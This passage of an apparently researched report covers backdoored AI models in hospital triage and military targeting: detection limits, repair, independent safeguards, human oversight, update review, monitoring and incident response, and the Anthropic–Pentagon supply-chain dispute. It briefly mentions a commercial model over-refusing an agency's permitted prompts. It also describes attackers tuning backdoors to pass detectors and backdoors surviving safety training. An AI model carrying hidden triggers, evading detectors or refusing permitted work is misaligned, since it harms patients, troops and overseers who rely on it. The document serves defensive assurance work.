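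The 90 per cent detection rate is just as uncertain, because researchers measured it on backdoors they chose. An attacker can run a published detector on several versions of a backdoor and deliver one that passes. If the detector catches only 5 per cent of that attacker's backdoors, the same as its false-alarm rate, a model with a 1 in 10 chance of compromise before the test still has a 1 in 10 chance afterwards, whether it passes or fails.

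### Cleaning a model and checking the result

Reviewers who find a backdoor may want to repair the model, especially if it was expensive to train. They can remove the internal units that seem to carry the backdoor (pruning), train the model further on clean data, or use it to teach a new model with clean examples. TrojAI scored such repairs by multiplying the share of attack success removed by the share of normal accuracy kept. A repair that cut attack success from 100 to 10 per cent and accuracy from 95 to 90 per cent would score 0.9 × 0.947, or about 0.85.

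In the programme's image-classification round, attacks still succeeded 24 per cent of the time after a simple pruning method was applied. Pruning also reduced the accuracy of backdoored models to 71 per cent and of clean models to 51 per cent, so repairing a clean model could do more damage than the suspected backdoor. A more elaborate method, which corrects a model's activations for each input, cut attack success to 7 per cent and kept accuracy at 96 per cent or higher. Its developers had trained it on 288 models, half of them backdoored. In a separate test, attack success rose from 18 to 29 per cent when the method's reference images came from a different kind of data.

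Further training can fail in a more misleading way, by hiding a backdoor without removing it. *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study described by Reese and colleagues, found that language models kept their backdoors through standard safety training. Training against hostile prompts sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the behaviour. Another study they cite poisoned 0.1 per cent of the text used for initial training. For three of the attacker's four goals, the effects survived the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

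Rounding the weights to save space can also disrupt a backdoor. Tanveer found that rounding them to four bits stopped every backdoor he tested from producing its exact target, but removing 1 per cent of the units left the Phi-2 backdoor intact. He did not test whether the rounded models remained useful or whether an attacker could design a backdoor to survive rounding.

Reviewers can check fairly easily whether a particular trigger has been removed. If they run 300 varied inputs containing that trigger and the backdoor never activates, they can be 95 per cent confident that it now activates on less than about 1 per cent of such inputs. But they learn little about similar words that also worked as triggers, and nothing about a second backdoor they haven't found. For those, the same 3/*p* limit applies as before the repair.

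Retraining from scratch avoids having to find every trigger. The developer starts with new random weights, uses checked data, and runs the training on machines the intruder could not reach. This is realistic for a small vehicle classifier, but rarely for a hospital's language model. Fine-tuning the suspect model is not equivalent, because it starts from weights that may contain the backdoor. No test of the retrained model can establish that the backdoor is gone, so the evidence comes mainly from records of the data and the training.

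## Designing for a compromised model and deciding whether to accept the risk

Because no test can rule out a backdoor, designers have to assume that the model contains one and ask what else would stop a wrong output from hurting someone. They can add barriers that don't depend on the model's weights, and an official can then judge the whole system rather than the model alone.

### Barriers outside the model

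A second sensor helps most if it measures something different. For example, a thermal camera can help when a painted trigger causes a model using an ordinary camera to misidentify a target. But if a single model combines both images, a backdoor in that model can override the thermal data. The thermal channel therefore needs its own software and its own way to stop the weapon from firing.

Using another company's model to check the first one also catches fewer ordinary mistakes than one might expect. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of legal questions correctly, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), the more accurate two models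 are, the more their errors coincide, even if they come from different companies.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.59 between different models' errors in rough numerical estimates. If *n* estimates all have correlation *ρ* with each other, their average is about as reliable as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With *ρ* at 0.59, thirty estimates are worth about 1.65.

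A second model won't contain the first one's backdoor unless the attacker reached something the two models share. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that a different vendor is weak evidence of independence, since vendors train on overlapping public data and build on common base models. A few hundred poisoned web pages could end up in both models' training data. An official should ask whether the two suppliers used the same base model, image collection, labelling company or conversion software. If they didn't, the second model may be a good defence against tampering even though both models make similar mistakes in fog.

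A fixed limit is a rule that engineers write in ordinary code, outside the model. Ordering software might block any paracetamol order above 4,000 mg a day, which would stop the doubled dose that researchers planted in medical language models. A weapon's control software might block firing into a no-strike area around a hospital, whatever the classifier outputs. A backdoor in the weights can't override such a rule as long as it runs last and uses data the model doesn't supply.

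Kroll and Berzins note that limits of this kind can support the strong claim that anything a system does within them is safe, but that the assumptions behind this claim are hard to validate. The no-strike map may not show a clinic that opened after it was made, and a paracetamol dose within the limit, such as 3,900 mg, can harm someone with a damaged liver. A dose ceiling also can't correct the model's failure to recommend a drug that the patient needs.

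The nearest experiment, reported in *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), tested rules for paperwork rather than doses. Six language models wrote simulated radiology records, and nearly half of the task versions included a document with a misleading statement, such as the wrong side of the body. With access permissions as the only safeguard, 19.4 per cent of runs contained a serious error. Eleven fixed rules lowered this to 16.7 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance, and a second language model that checked each entry lowered it to 13.2 per cent. About two-thirds of the actions the safeguards blocked would have been harmless. Nobody had tampered with these models, so the figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest that rules catch few errors their writers didn't anticipate.

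When two channels disagree, the system needs a safe default. A drone can usually hold fire and look again. Triage software should treat a scan as urgent if either of two programs flags it, because a rule that required both would let one tampered program suppress every alarm. Accepting either flag takes more staff time, because if each program wrongly flags 5 per cent of normal scans, independently of the other, the pair will flag 9.75 per cent. Holding fire can also be dangerous, since an air-defence crew that waits may lose its base, and an enemy who could cause disagreement at will could stop a unit from firing.

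### When two channels fail together

The earlier figure of once in a million, for two channels that each fail once in 1,000 uses, holds only if their failures are independent. Engineers often allow for shared causes with a "beta factor", *β*, the share of each channel's failures that strike both at once. If each channel fails with probability *p*, both fail with a probability of about

*βp* + [(1 − *β*)*p*]<sup>2</sup>.

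The first term covers shared failures and the second covers coincidence. With *p* at 1 in 1,000, this gives:

| Share of failures in common | How often both channels fail |
|---|---|
| None | Once in 1,000,000 uses |
| 1% | Once in 91,000 |
| 10% | Once in 10,000 |
| All, as with an ordinary fault in shared weights | Once in 1,000 |

If two channels each fail once in 1,000 uses and share even 1 per cent of their failures, they fail together 11 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. A third channel hardly helps if it shares the same causes of failure. If 10 per cent of failures are common to all three, they still fail together about once in 10,000 uses.

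These figures suit faults better than attacks, because engineers can estimate *β* from past failures of pumps or power supplies but cannot do so for an attacker. Suppose a trigger fools the first classifier 95 per cent of the time, while the second channel still fails once in 1,000 uses. Both then fail for about one in 1,050 vehicles carrying the trigger, and the second channel provides nearly all the protection. If the enemy waits for weather in which the second channel misses one vehicle in five, both fail 19 per cent of the time. If both channels run the same tampered weights and respond to the same trigger, they can fail together almost every time it appears, far more often than the table's last row shows.

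For attacks, it is more useful to list what an intruder would have to access to defeat both channels. If one update server or one maintenance account is enough, the two channels count as a single channel.

### Whether people catch wrong advice

Designers often treat the person who approves each shot or prescription as the last barrier. Kroll and Berzins warn that human supervisors are often ineffective because they come to depend on the automation, grow tired of alarms or lose skills they no longer practise. How often this happens varies widely between recent experiments.

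*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 46 dermatology physicians answered questions, then saw an AI's answer with citations and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. In 48 cases, however, the physician had been right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no citation supported the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, but the difference is large, and an attacker could train a model to attach convincing references to its wrong answers.

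Having other models check a model's answers may help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, 72 physicians assessed six cases with ChatGPT's advice, which contained planted errors in three cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a rating of each answer, averaged from three models of different families. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, though the trial can't show which addition made the difference.

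Training alone doesn't solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial, recruited 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Those given AI output with some planted errors scored 73.3 per cent, against 84.9 per cent for those given output with none.

An older mammography experiment, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, found a much larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists saw ten correct suggestions from a supposed AI, then 40 more, of which 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced ones. Because its first suggestions were all correct, the supposed AI resembles a backdoored model, which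 users learn to trust before the trigger appears.

Other medical results are more encouraging. In a pathology trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and its errors led to harmful mistakes in 12 of those 120. In *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, a study of brain scans, software alone missed 45 bleeds and radiologists missed 12, with no misses in common. That is weak evidence of good teamwork, because the published rates imply about 1,100 bleeds, and two independent readers would have shared only about half a miss by chance. The software also flagged 12.65 per cent of scans without a bleed, which gave radiologists good reason not to rely on it.

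Military studies have found at least as much distrust of AI as overreliance on it. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested a replica of a real targeting aid on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants tended to distrust the AI, especially when a strike threatened high collateral damage. Explanations reduced that distrust, which helps if the model is sound, but a tampered model could also generate explanations that lead people to trust it.

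*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 West Point cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from its wings and tail, then received advice and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft's features against a guide, the predicted rate of following wrong AI advice was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjustment for differences between the groups. Both groups rejected correct advice much more often than they accepted wrong advice.

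Rejecting a correct identification can also kill people. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting what Kahn and colleagues describe as a correct identification by the ship's combat system.

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, reports Australian experiments in which AI labels had no significant effect on decisions to shoot in simple scenes, where participants trusted their own eyes.

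Much of the variation may arise because people resist wrong advice when they can check it themselves, but accept it when checking is hard or the advice looks well supported. Asking people for their own answer first isn't enough, since the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study had already given one. The Patriot case showed that operators also need time and a source of information the model can't influence. None of the military experiments described here tested whether people notice a vehicle the model failed to mark.

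An organisation should measure how well human review works by planting wrong outputs in trials with its own staff, and should assume no more protection than the results support. Reviewers who catch two-thirds of wrong outputs reduce the harm to a third, far short of the reduction to 1 in 1,000 that a designer might assume for a second sensor.

### Building the assurance case

An assurance case combines these barriers and the evidence about the model in one argument. Each claim has to be falsifiable, such as "a wrong label alone cannot lead to a strike", and the author has to explain why the evidence supports it. The author also has to look for "defeaters", counter-evidence that would show the claim is false or the evidence is irrelevant, and either rebut each one or record it as a remaining risk.

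In 2021, researchers at the University of York published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for assuring learned components. Developers first define what the component does in the wider system and the safety requirements it must meet. They then justify the training data, training process, tests and deployment, and write part of the safety argument at each stage. Like European learning assurance, AMLAS mainly addresses ordinary failures, so a team concerned about tampering also has to ask who had access at each stage.

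Kapusta and colleagues recommend deciding, before the assessments begin, what evidence each claim needs and how reviewers will accept it. This makes it harder to lower the standard after disappointing results.

#### A vehicle-identification aid

Suppose the top claim is that the aid creates no unacceptable risk of strikes on friendly or civilian vehicles when operators use it on roads outside towns.

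| Supporting claim | Evidence | Counter-evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The device runs the approved version | Signed files; attestation at the depot | Someone could change the model in memory during a mission |
| Nobody planted hidden behaviour before approval | Data records; training on controlled machines; several detectors; a red team | Detectors miss unfamiliar backdoors; insiders had access |
| A wrong label alone cannot lead to a strike | Separate thermal channel; transponder check; no-strike areas in ordinary code | Civilian vehicles carry no military transponder |
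| Operators reject wrong labels in time | Trials with planted errors and realistic deadlines | Crews in a trial may expect errors |

Nobody can prove the claim about tampering in the second row, so the third claim has to hold even if the second is false. The third claim probably does hold for friendly vehicles with working transponders, but it is the weakest step in the case when applied to civilian vehicles, because a thermal image of a lorry doesn't show who is driving it. The official could require an observer's report before any strike on a vehicle that the aid has labelled hostile, or reject the case for roads that civilians use.

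#### An imaging triage tool

Here the top claim might be that the tool never makes a patient with a brain bleed wait dangerously long for a reading.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Counter-evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The server runs the approved version | Signed list of files and settings | The vendor could update it without telling the hospital |
| Nobody planted hidden behaviour before approval | Vendor's data records; tests on the hospital's own scans | The vendor keeps its training data secret |
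| A missed flag cannot delay an emergency scan beyond 60 minutes | A timer in the hospital's own scheduling system moves unread scans to the front | Too few radiologists work at night |
| Radiologists read unflagged scans with equal care | Audits; planted cases | Staff may come to treat "unflagged" as "normal" |

The claim about tampering is again in the second row, and it is even harder to support because the hospital can't search the training data. The timer makes the case less dependent on that claim because it works the same way whether the model missed a bleed through error or sabotage.

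Staffing is the weakest step. One radiologist who takes six minutes per scan can read ten an hour, so the hospital will miss the 60-minute limit if emergency scans keep arriving faster than that. It can check the arrival rate in its records before it buys anything.

#### The danger of arguing for a conclusion

Critics argue that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because an author who has to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. The usual example is the British Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft type was safe because it had flown for so long, and had missed the dangers that led to the fire. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has argued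 that analysts should instead try to show that a system is unsafe.

Defenders reply that every approval rests on an argument, and that a written argument at least gives opponents something to attack. Newer methods, including Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's Assurance 2.0, require authors to search for defeaters (reasons the argument might be wrong) and record how they dealt with them. This answers much of the criticism, but only if someone independent does some of the searching. For tampering, that person should start by assuming the model has a backdoor and try to trace a path from it to a death. The temptation the critics describe is particularly strong here because a backdoored model's excellent test results are what an author hopes to find.

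### Accepting, restricting or refusing

The person who accepts the remaining risk shouldn't be the author of the assurance case. In American defence, one official accepts the safety risk and another accepts the cybersecurity risk. Kapusta and colleagues' framework requires someone to accept the top claim but doesn't assign the role. A programme should therefore name one official to sign for the physical consequences of tampering, or each official may assume that the other has accepted them. For a medical device, the manufacturer judges the risk of the product as sold, but only the hospital knows its staffing and settings, so the hospital should name a senior clinician or executive to accept the risk of using the device there.

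That person can often restrict a model instead of refusing it. *Measures and Metrics of ML Data and Models*, a 2024 paper by Werner, Schumeg and colleagues on US Army weapons, suggests barring a model from conditions in which testers know it fails. It also proposes scoring a model by how serious each kind of error is, so that a missed target and an attack on a friendly vehicle count differently.

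Both ideas work for known faults. With a backdoor, nobody knows which conditions to exclude, so the official has to restrict what a wrong answer can do. The vehicle aid might be allowed to direct cameras but not weapons. The triage tool might be allowed to move scans up the queue as long as the timer protects the rest. If a wrong answer could still kill someone and no independent safeguard would prevent it, the official should refuse to accept the risk.

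Refusing to use a model can also cause harm, because people make mistakes without it. Suppose soldiers would carry out ten wrong strikes in a campaign without the model and four with it, but a successful backdoor attack would add 300. On average, the model prevents harm only if the chance of such an attack is below 6/300, or 2 per cent. Nobody can estimate that chance precisely enough to rely on the answer. If an independent channel would stop nine in ten of the extra strikes, the attack would add only 30 and the threshold would rise to 20 per cent. The official would still have to judge whether the chance of an attack is below that threshold, but would have a much larger margin for error.

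## Updating, monitoring and restoring a model in use

Soon after an official accepts one version of a model, the supplier will want to replace it, because hospitals buy new scanners, armies change the markings on their vehicles, and researchers find flaws in the surrounding software. The new version may have been trained on data that nobody checked last time, and different people may have had access to its weights. Tests of the old version are poor evidence about hidden behaviour in the new one, so reviewers have to repeat much of their work.

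Suppose each update has a 1 in 1,000 chance of introducing a backdoor. If a supplier updates monthly for five years, the chance that at least one of the 60 updates introduces a backdoor is 1 − 0.999<sup>60</sup>, or about 5.8 per cent. With yearly updates it is about 0.5 per cent. Nobody knows the true chance per update, but the cumulative risk grows with every release. Refusing updates isn't safe either, because the old version keeps its known faults and any backdoor it already contains.

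### Which changes need fresh review

An American manufacturer normally needs a new FDA submission for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A developer that retrains its model every few months might have to file repeatedly. In December 2022 Congress therefore let the FDA authorise a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new submission.

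The FDA's final guidance, first issued in December 2024, recommends that a predetermined change control plan have three parts. The first lists the specific changes, such as retraining to improve sensitivity or accepting images from another make of scanner. The second explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it against set pass marks and distribute it. The third weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together. The device must keep its intended use. The manufacturer can't release a retrained model under the plan if it fails the plan's tests, and changing the plan itself generally requires another FDA review.

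With such a plan, the FDA judges the process that will produce future models instead of each finished model, which makes the process a target. Someone who poisons the new training data can use an authorised update to put a backdoored model into every hospital that uses the product, and that model would probably pass accuracy tests. Manufacturers can reduce this risk by adding security steps to the plan, such as having two people approve new data, searching each version for hidden behaviour and comparing its outputs with the old version's. A plan can also help after an attack, because the manufacturer may be able to release a clean retrained model without waiting months for clearance.

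The Pentagon has no close equivalent. Under Instruction 8510.01, an authorisation to operate normally expires within three years, and the authorising official then decides whether to renew it. Programmes that meet the department's standards for continuous monitoring can receive a continuing authorisation instead. Both kinds of authorisation are scheduled around the computer system rather than the model. Directive 3000.09 is stricter about autonomous weapons. It requires engineers to retest a weapon after changes, including those caused by machine learning, and senior officials to review it again if its algorithms, missions or targets change substantially.

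| Change | Evidence to renew | FDA device with a change plan | US military system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security patch outside the model | Same answers on stored test cases | Usually no new submission | Usually stays under the existing authorisation |
| Retraining on similar data | Data records, accuracy, search for hidden behaviour | No new submission if the plan covers it and the model passes | Existing authorisation can continue if the risk is unchanged; weapons need retesting |
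| New make of scanner or sensor | Tests on its images | No new submission if the plan lists it | New authorisation if the risk has changed |
| Different base model | All evidence about the model | Probably a new submission | New assessment of the model; the official decides about the system |
| New disease or type of target | All of the above, plus trials with users | New submission | New senior review for an autonomous weapon if the difference is substantial |

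A medical product may rely on a general-purpose language model from a company that neither the hospital nor the manufacturer controls, and that company may replace the model. In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA raises the possibility of monitoring this underlying model as well as the manufacturer's own, according to National Law Review (2026). It also asks how duties should apply when the manufacturer has no control over the underlying model. Comments closed on 19 October.

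### Who may alter an accepted model

The same question was central to a 2026 dispute between Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, and the US Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department had used a version of Claude called Claude Gov since March 2025. Anthropic's terms prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The department demanded permission for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused on 26 February 2026. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the next day that the company was a supply-chain risk and signed formal determinations under two statutes on 3 March.

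In a memorandum giving the department's reasons, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and that the department would be using a "black box" that might contain backdoors. By the summer, the government had changed its argument and was relying on the risk that Anthropic would supply a poisoned update.

In an April court filing, Anthropic said it had no "kill switch" and could not see or control its models once the Pentagon had deployed them, Axios' *Anthropic* reports. According to the company's evidence in California, Anthropic hands the model to the department or a contractor and has no access to it afterwards. The deployed copy doesn't change by itself, and updating it means training a new model to replace it. Cloud providers and the department test each new model before use. The government offered nothing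 to rebut this evidence.

Anthropic's evidence resolves the concern about sabotage during an operation, but not the concern about a poisoned update. The department tests a model by giving it realistic prompts and comparing its answers with earlier results and human answers. These tests would probably miss a backdoor, but every outside supplier of a large model poses that risk. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, so the only difference was the government's distrust of Anthropic.

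#### Two courts and two statutes

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California. The statute at issue, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Lin held that this covers covert acts and hacks, not open disagreement about contract terms. She found no basis for suspecting Anthropic of planning sabotage, and noted that Michael had emailed the company the day after the designation saying the two sides were "very close" to a deal. She also ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements and denied it due process, though the department remained free to choose another supplier.

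On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit federal appeals court ruled 2-1 for the department under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The act covers "any person" who may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation and that the act requires no bad motive, as National Law Review explains.

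Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude Gov after deployment. The majority relied instead on Anthropic's control over training and future updates. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) quotes the judges as writing that the department could not use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber".

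The majority accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions. It had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute but disagreed with her about retaliation. In the extract published in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Katsas wrote that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's advocacy.

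The majority ends its opinion by noting that an over-restricted model might shut down during an operation, while an unrestricted one might invent targets. It leaves it to the President and the secretary to balance these dangers, in a passage that RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reproduces.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage", and so covers only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. She warned that under the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. National Law Review adds that the government could now designate any software company that can push updates or cut off a customer for not paying.

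Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request, arguing that the ruling would discourage developers from adopting safeguards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed it on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Meanwhile, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. The ruling doesn't bar other federal agencies from using Claude (Associated Press, carried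 by myMotherLode).

#### Disclosed restrictions and covert tampering

The D.C. Circuit was interpreting a procurement law, and its use of "manipulate" is much broader than tampering, which requires an unauthorized change. If a supplier trains a refusal into a model and discloses it, and the buyer tests and accepts the model, the refusal is part of the approved version.

| | Disclosed restriction | Covert tampering |
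|---|---|---|
| Does the buyer know? | Yes, from the contract and documents | No |
| Would ordinary tests reveal it? | Yes, if testers request the restricted task | Usually not, if it waits for a trigger |
| What can the buyer do beforehand? | Negotiate, choose another model or prepare a substitute | Limit the damage any wrong answer could do |
| What should staff do when it appears? | Use the substitute and contact the supplier | Treat it as a security incident |

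A disclosed restriction can still do harm if the model refuses more than the buyer expected. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used a commercial version of Claude that refused some of the agency's prompts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the agency thought this was malicious, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. Testers can check for unexpected refusals by counting how often the model refuses realistic tasks, including permitted tasks that resemble prohibited ones.

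Buyers also need to know which limits are trained into the model and which are only in the contract. Lin found that the two prohibitions on military use were purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The D.C. Circuit majority emphasised that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude. Both statements can be true, since a model may refuse some tasks while other limits exist only in the contract. An official who confused the two kinds of limit would test for the wrong thing.

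Good motives don't make a secret change acceptable. A supplier that worried about civilian deaths and secretly trained the next version to report fewer targets would be tampering, and so would a unit that removed a refusal from the delivered weights without approval. It is safest to let nobody change an accepted model on their own. The supplier can propose a new version, but independent testers should examine it and an official should approve it.

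### What monitoring would notice

Suppose a hospital's software reads 400 brain scans a day, of which 2 per cent, or eight, show a bleed. Its sensitivity, the share of bleeds it flags, is 95 per cent. An update then makes it miss every bleed on the 0.5 per cent of scans that contain a trigger. Sensitivity falls to

0.95 × 0.995 = 0.94525,

a drop of 0.475 percentage points. The hospital has to distinguish this drop from chance. With *n* confirmed bleeds, the standard error, a measure of how far chance typically moves the result, is √(0.95 × 0.05/*n*). The drop equals three standard errors when

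*n* = 9 × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.00475<sup>2</sup> ≈ 19,000.

At eight bleeds a day, that takes about six and a half years, and by then the software will have missed about 90 bleeds that it would have flagged without the fault. Even then, the hospital would have only an even chance of measuring a drop of three standard errors, because random variation is as likely to shrink the measured drop as to enlarge it. The calculation also assumes that the hospital knows the original sensitivity exactly and eventually finds every bleed the software missed.

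#### Checking subgroups

Breaking the results down by group can reveal the fault much sooner. Suppose the trigger is the label printed by one scanner, which produces two of the 400 daily scans. A bleed appears in that scanner's images about every 25 days. An untampered model would have a 0.05<sup>3</sup>, or 1 in 8,000, chance of missing three particular bleeds in a row, so three straight misses over about 75 days would be strong evidence of a fault. If staff watched 200 groups of this size, they could expect roughly one false alarm every three years.

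Staff can usefully group scans by characteristics such as scanner, hospital site, software version and referring clinic, as well as patients' age, sex and ethnicity. They can also count how often the software flags scans in each group, without waiting for a diagnosis. But none of this works if the trigger is unrelated to anything the hospital records.

#### Running known cases

Before an update reaches any patients, hospitals can run the old and new versions on a set of scans with confirmed diagnoses, kept where the vendor can't see them. If the set contains 600 randomly chosen scans with bleeds, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one has the trigger. On average three would, but three extra misses would be hard to notice when the model normally misses 30. Staff should therefore examine each scan that the old version flagged and the new one didn't. Ordinary retraining will change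 some answers too, so someone has to check whether the scans share a feature.

Choosing the cases deliberately works better. Three confirmed bleeds from each of the 200 groups also make 600 scans, and a trigger tied to any one group will appear in three of them. Between updates, the same model file should give the same verdicts on the same scans, apart from borderline cases affected by rounding. A clear change is a reason to investigate that day, but a backdoor present from the start will not cause one.

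Armed forces have a harder task because they often never learn what a distant vehicle was. They know where their own vehicles are, so they can drive them past the sensor with current markings and check how the model labels them. Like field trials, this won't expose a pattern that the enemy is saving for an attack. Someone also has to be responsible for looking at the results.

### Responding to suspected tampering

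Staff need to write and practise a response plan in advance, because restarting a server, the obvious first step, can destroy evidence. A restart may bring back a clean model within minutes, but it also erases any altered weights in memory.

1. Isolate the system. Disconnect it from the network and stop anyone from acting on its answers, but leave it switched on. Stop the same version from spreading to other sites or vehicles.
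2. Preserve the model and the logs. Copy the memory, weights, settings and access records, and hash the copies so that investigators can later show nobody changed them. Keep the input that produced the suspicious answer, since it may contain the trigger.
3. Fall back to another way of working. If patients or troops depend on the system, a second team should start this while the first isolates the machine. Radiologists can read scans in the order of urgency that the referring doctors give, and soldiers can use observers and transponders. Both groups need to have kept practising without the model.
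4. Restore a trusted version on a machine the intruder could not reach, with new passwords and keys.
5. Find the affected patients or engagements.
6. Report the incident to the supplier, the regulator or chain of command, and other users of the model.
7. Approve the system again before it returns to normal use.

Which version to trust depends on how the tampering happened. If someone altered the file on a hospital's server, the approved copy in storage should be sound. If someone poisoned the training data, every version trained on those data is suspect, and the hospital may have to go back several versions or work without the model. An older version may also need security patches before it is safe to connect. Staff should run the preserved suspicious input through the restored version, because if it gives the same wrong answer, they haven't gone back far enough.

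To find the affected patients, the hospital needs to know when the fault began and which version produced each result. If the fault in the monitoring example lasted 90 days, the software read 36,000 scans. About 180 carried the trigger, and three or four of those showed a bleed. The hospital can run the restored version on all 36,000 and ask radiologists to re-read only the scans where the two versions disagree. This comparison will miss affected scans if both versions contain the same backdoor, so radiologists should also re-read a sample of the scans where they agree.

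A military unit has to use the original sensor recordings to review engagements in which the model identified the target. It also has to correct labels that are still in use, such as one that keeps a vehicle on a target list. If a language model wrote intelligence summaries, analysts need to withdraw the affected ones and trace every later report that relied on them.

Reporting duties depend on who discovers the problem and what harm it caused. An American device manufacturer generally has ten working days to tell the FDA about a correction or removal meant to reduce a health risk. This duty, like those of hospitals and defence contractors, might not cover a tampered model that hasn't yet hurt anyone, unless Congress passes the pending Senate bill on reporting sabotage. A hospital or military unit should warn the supplier anyway, since other customers may be running the same model file.

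The final approval can be quick if the restored file and settings match the version that officials accepted before, but officials still have to make a new decision. The earlier approval relied on evidence that nobody could change the model without permission, so they now need to know how someone changed it and what will stop it from happening again.
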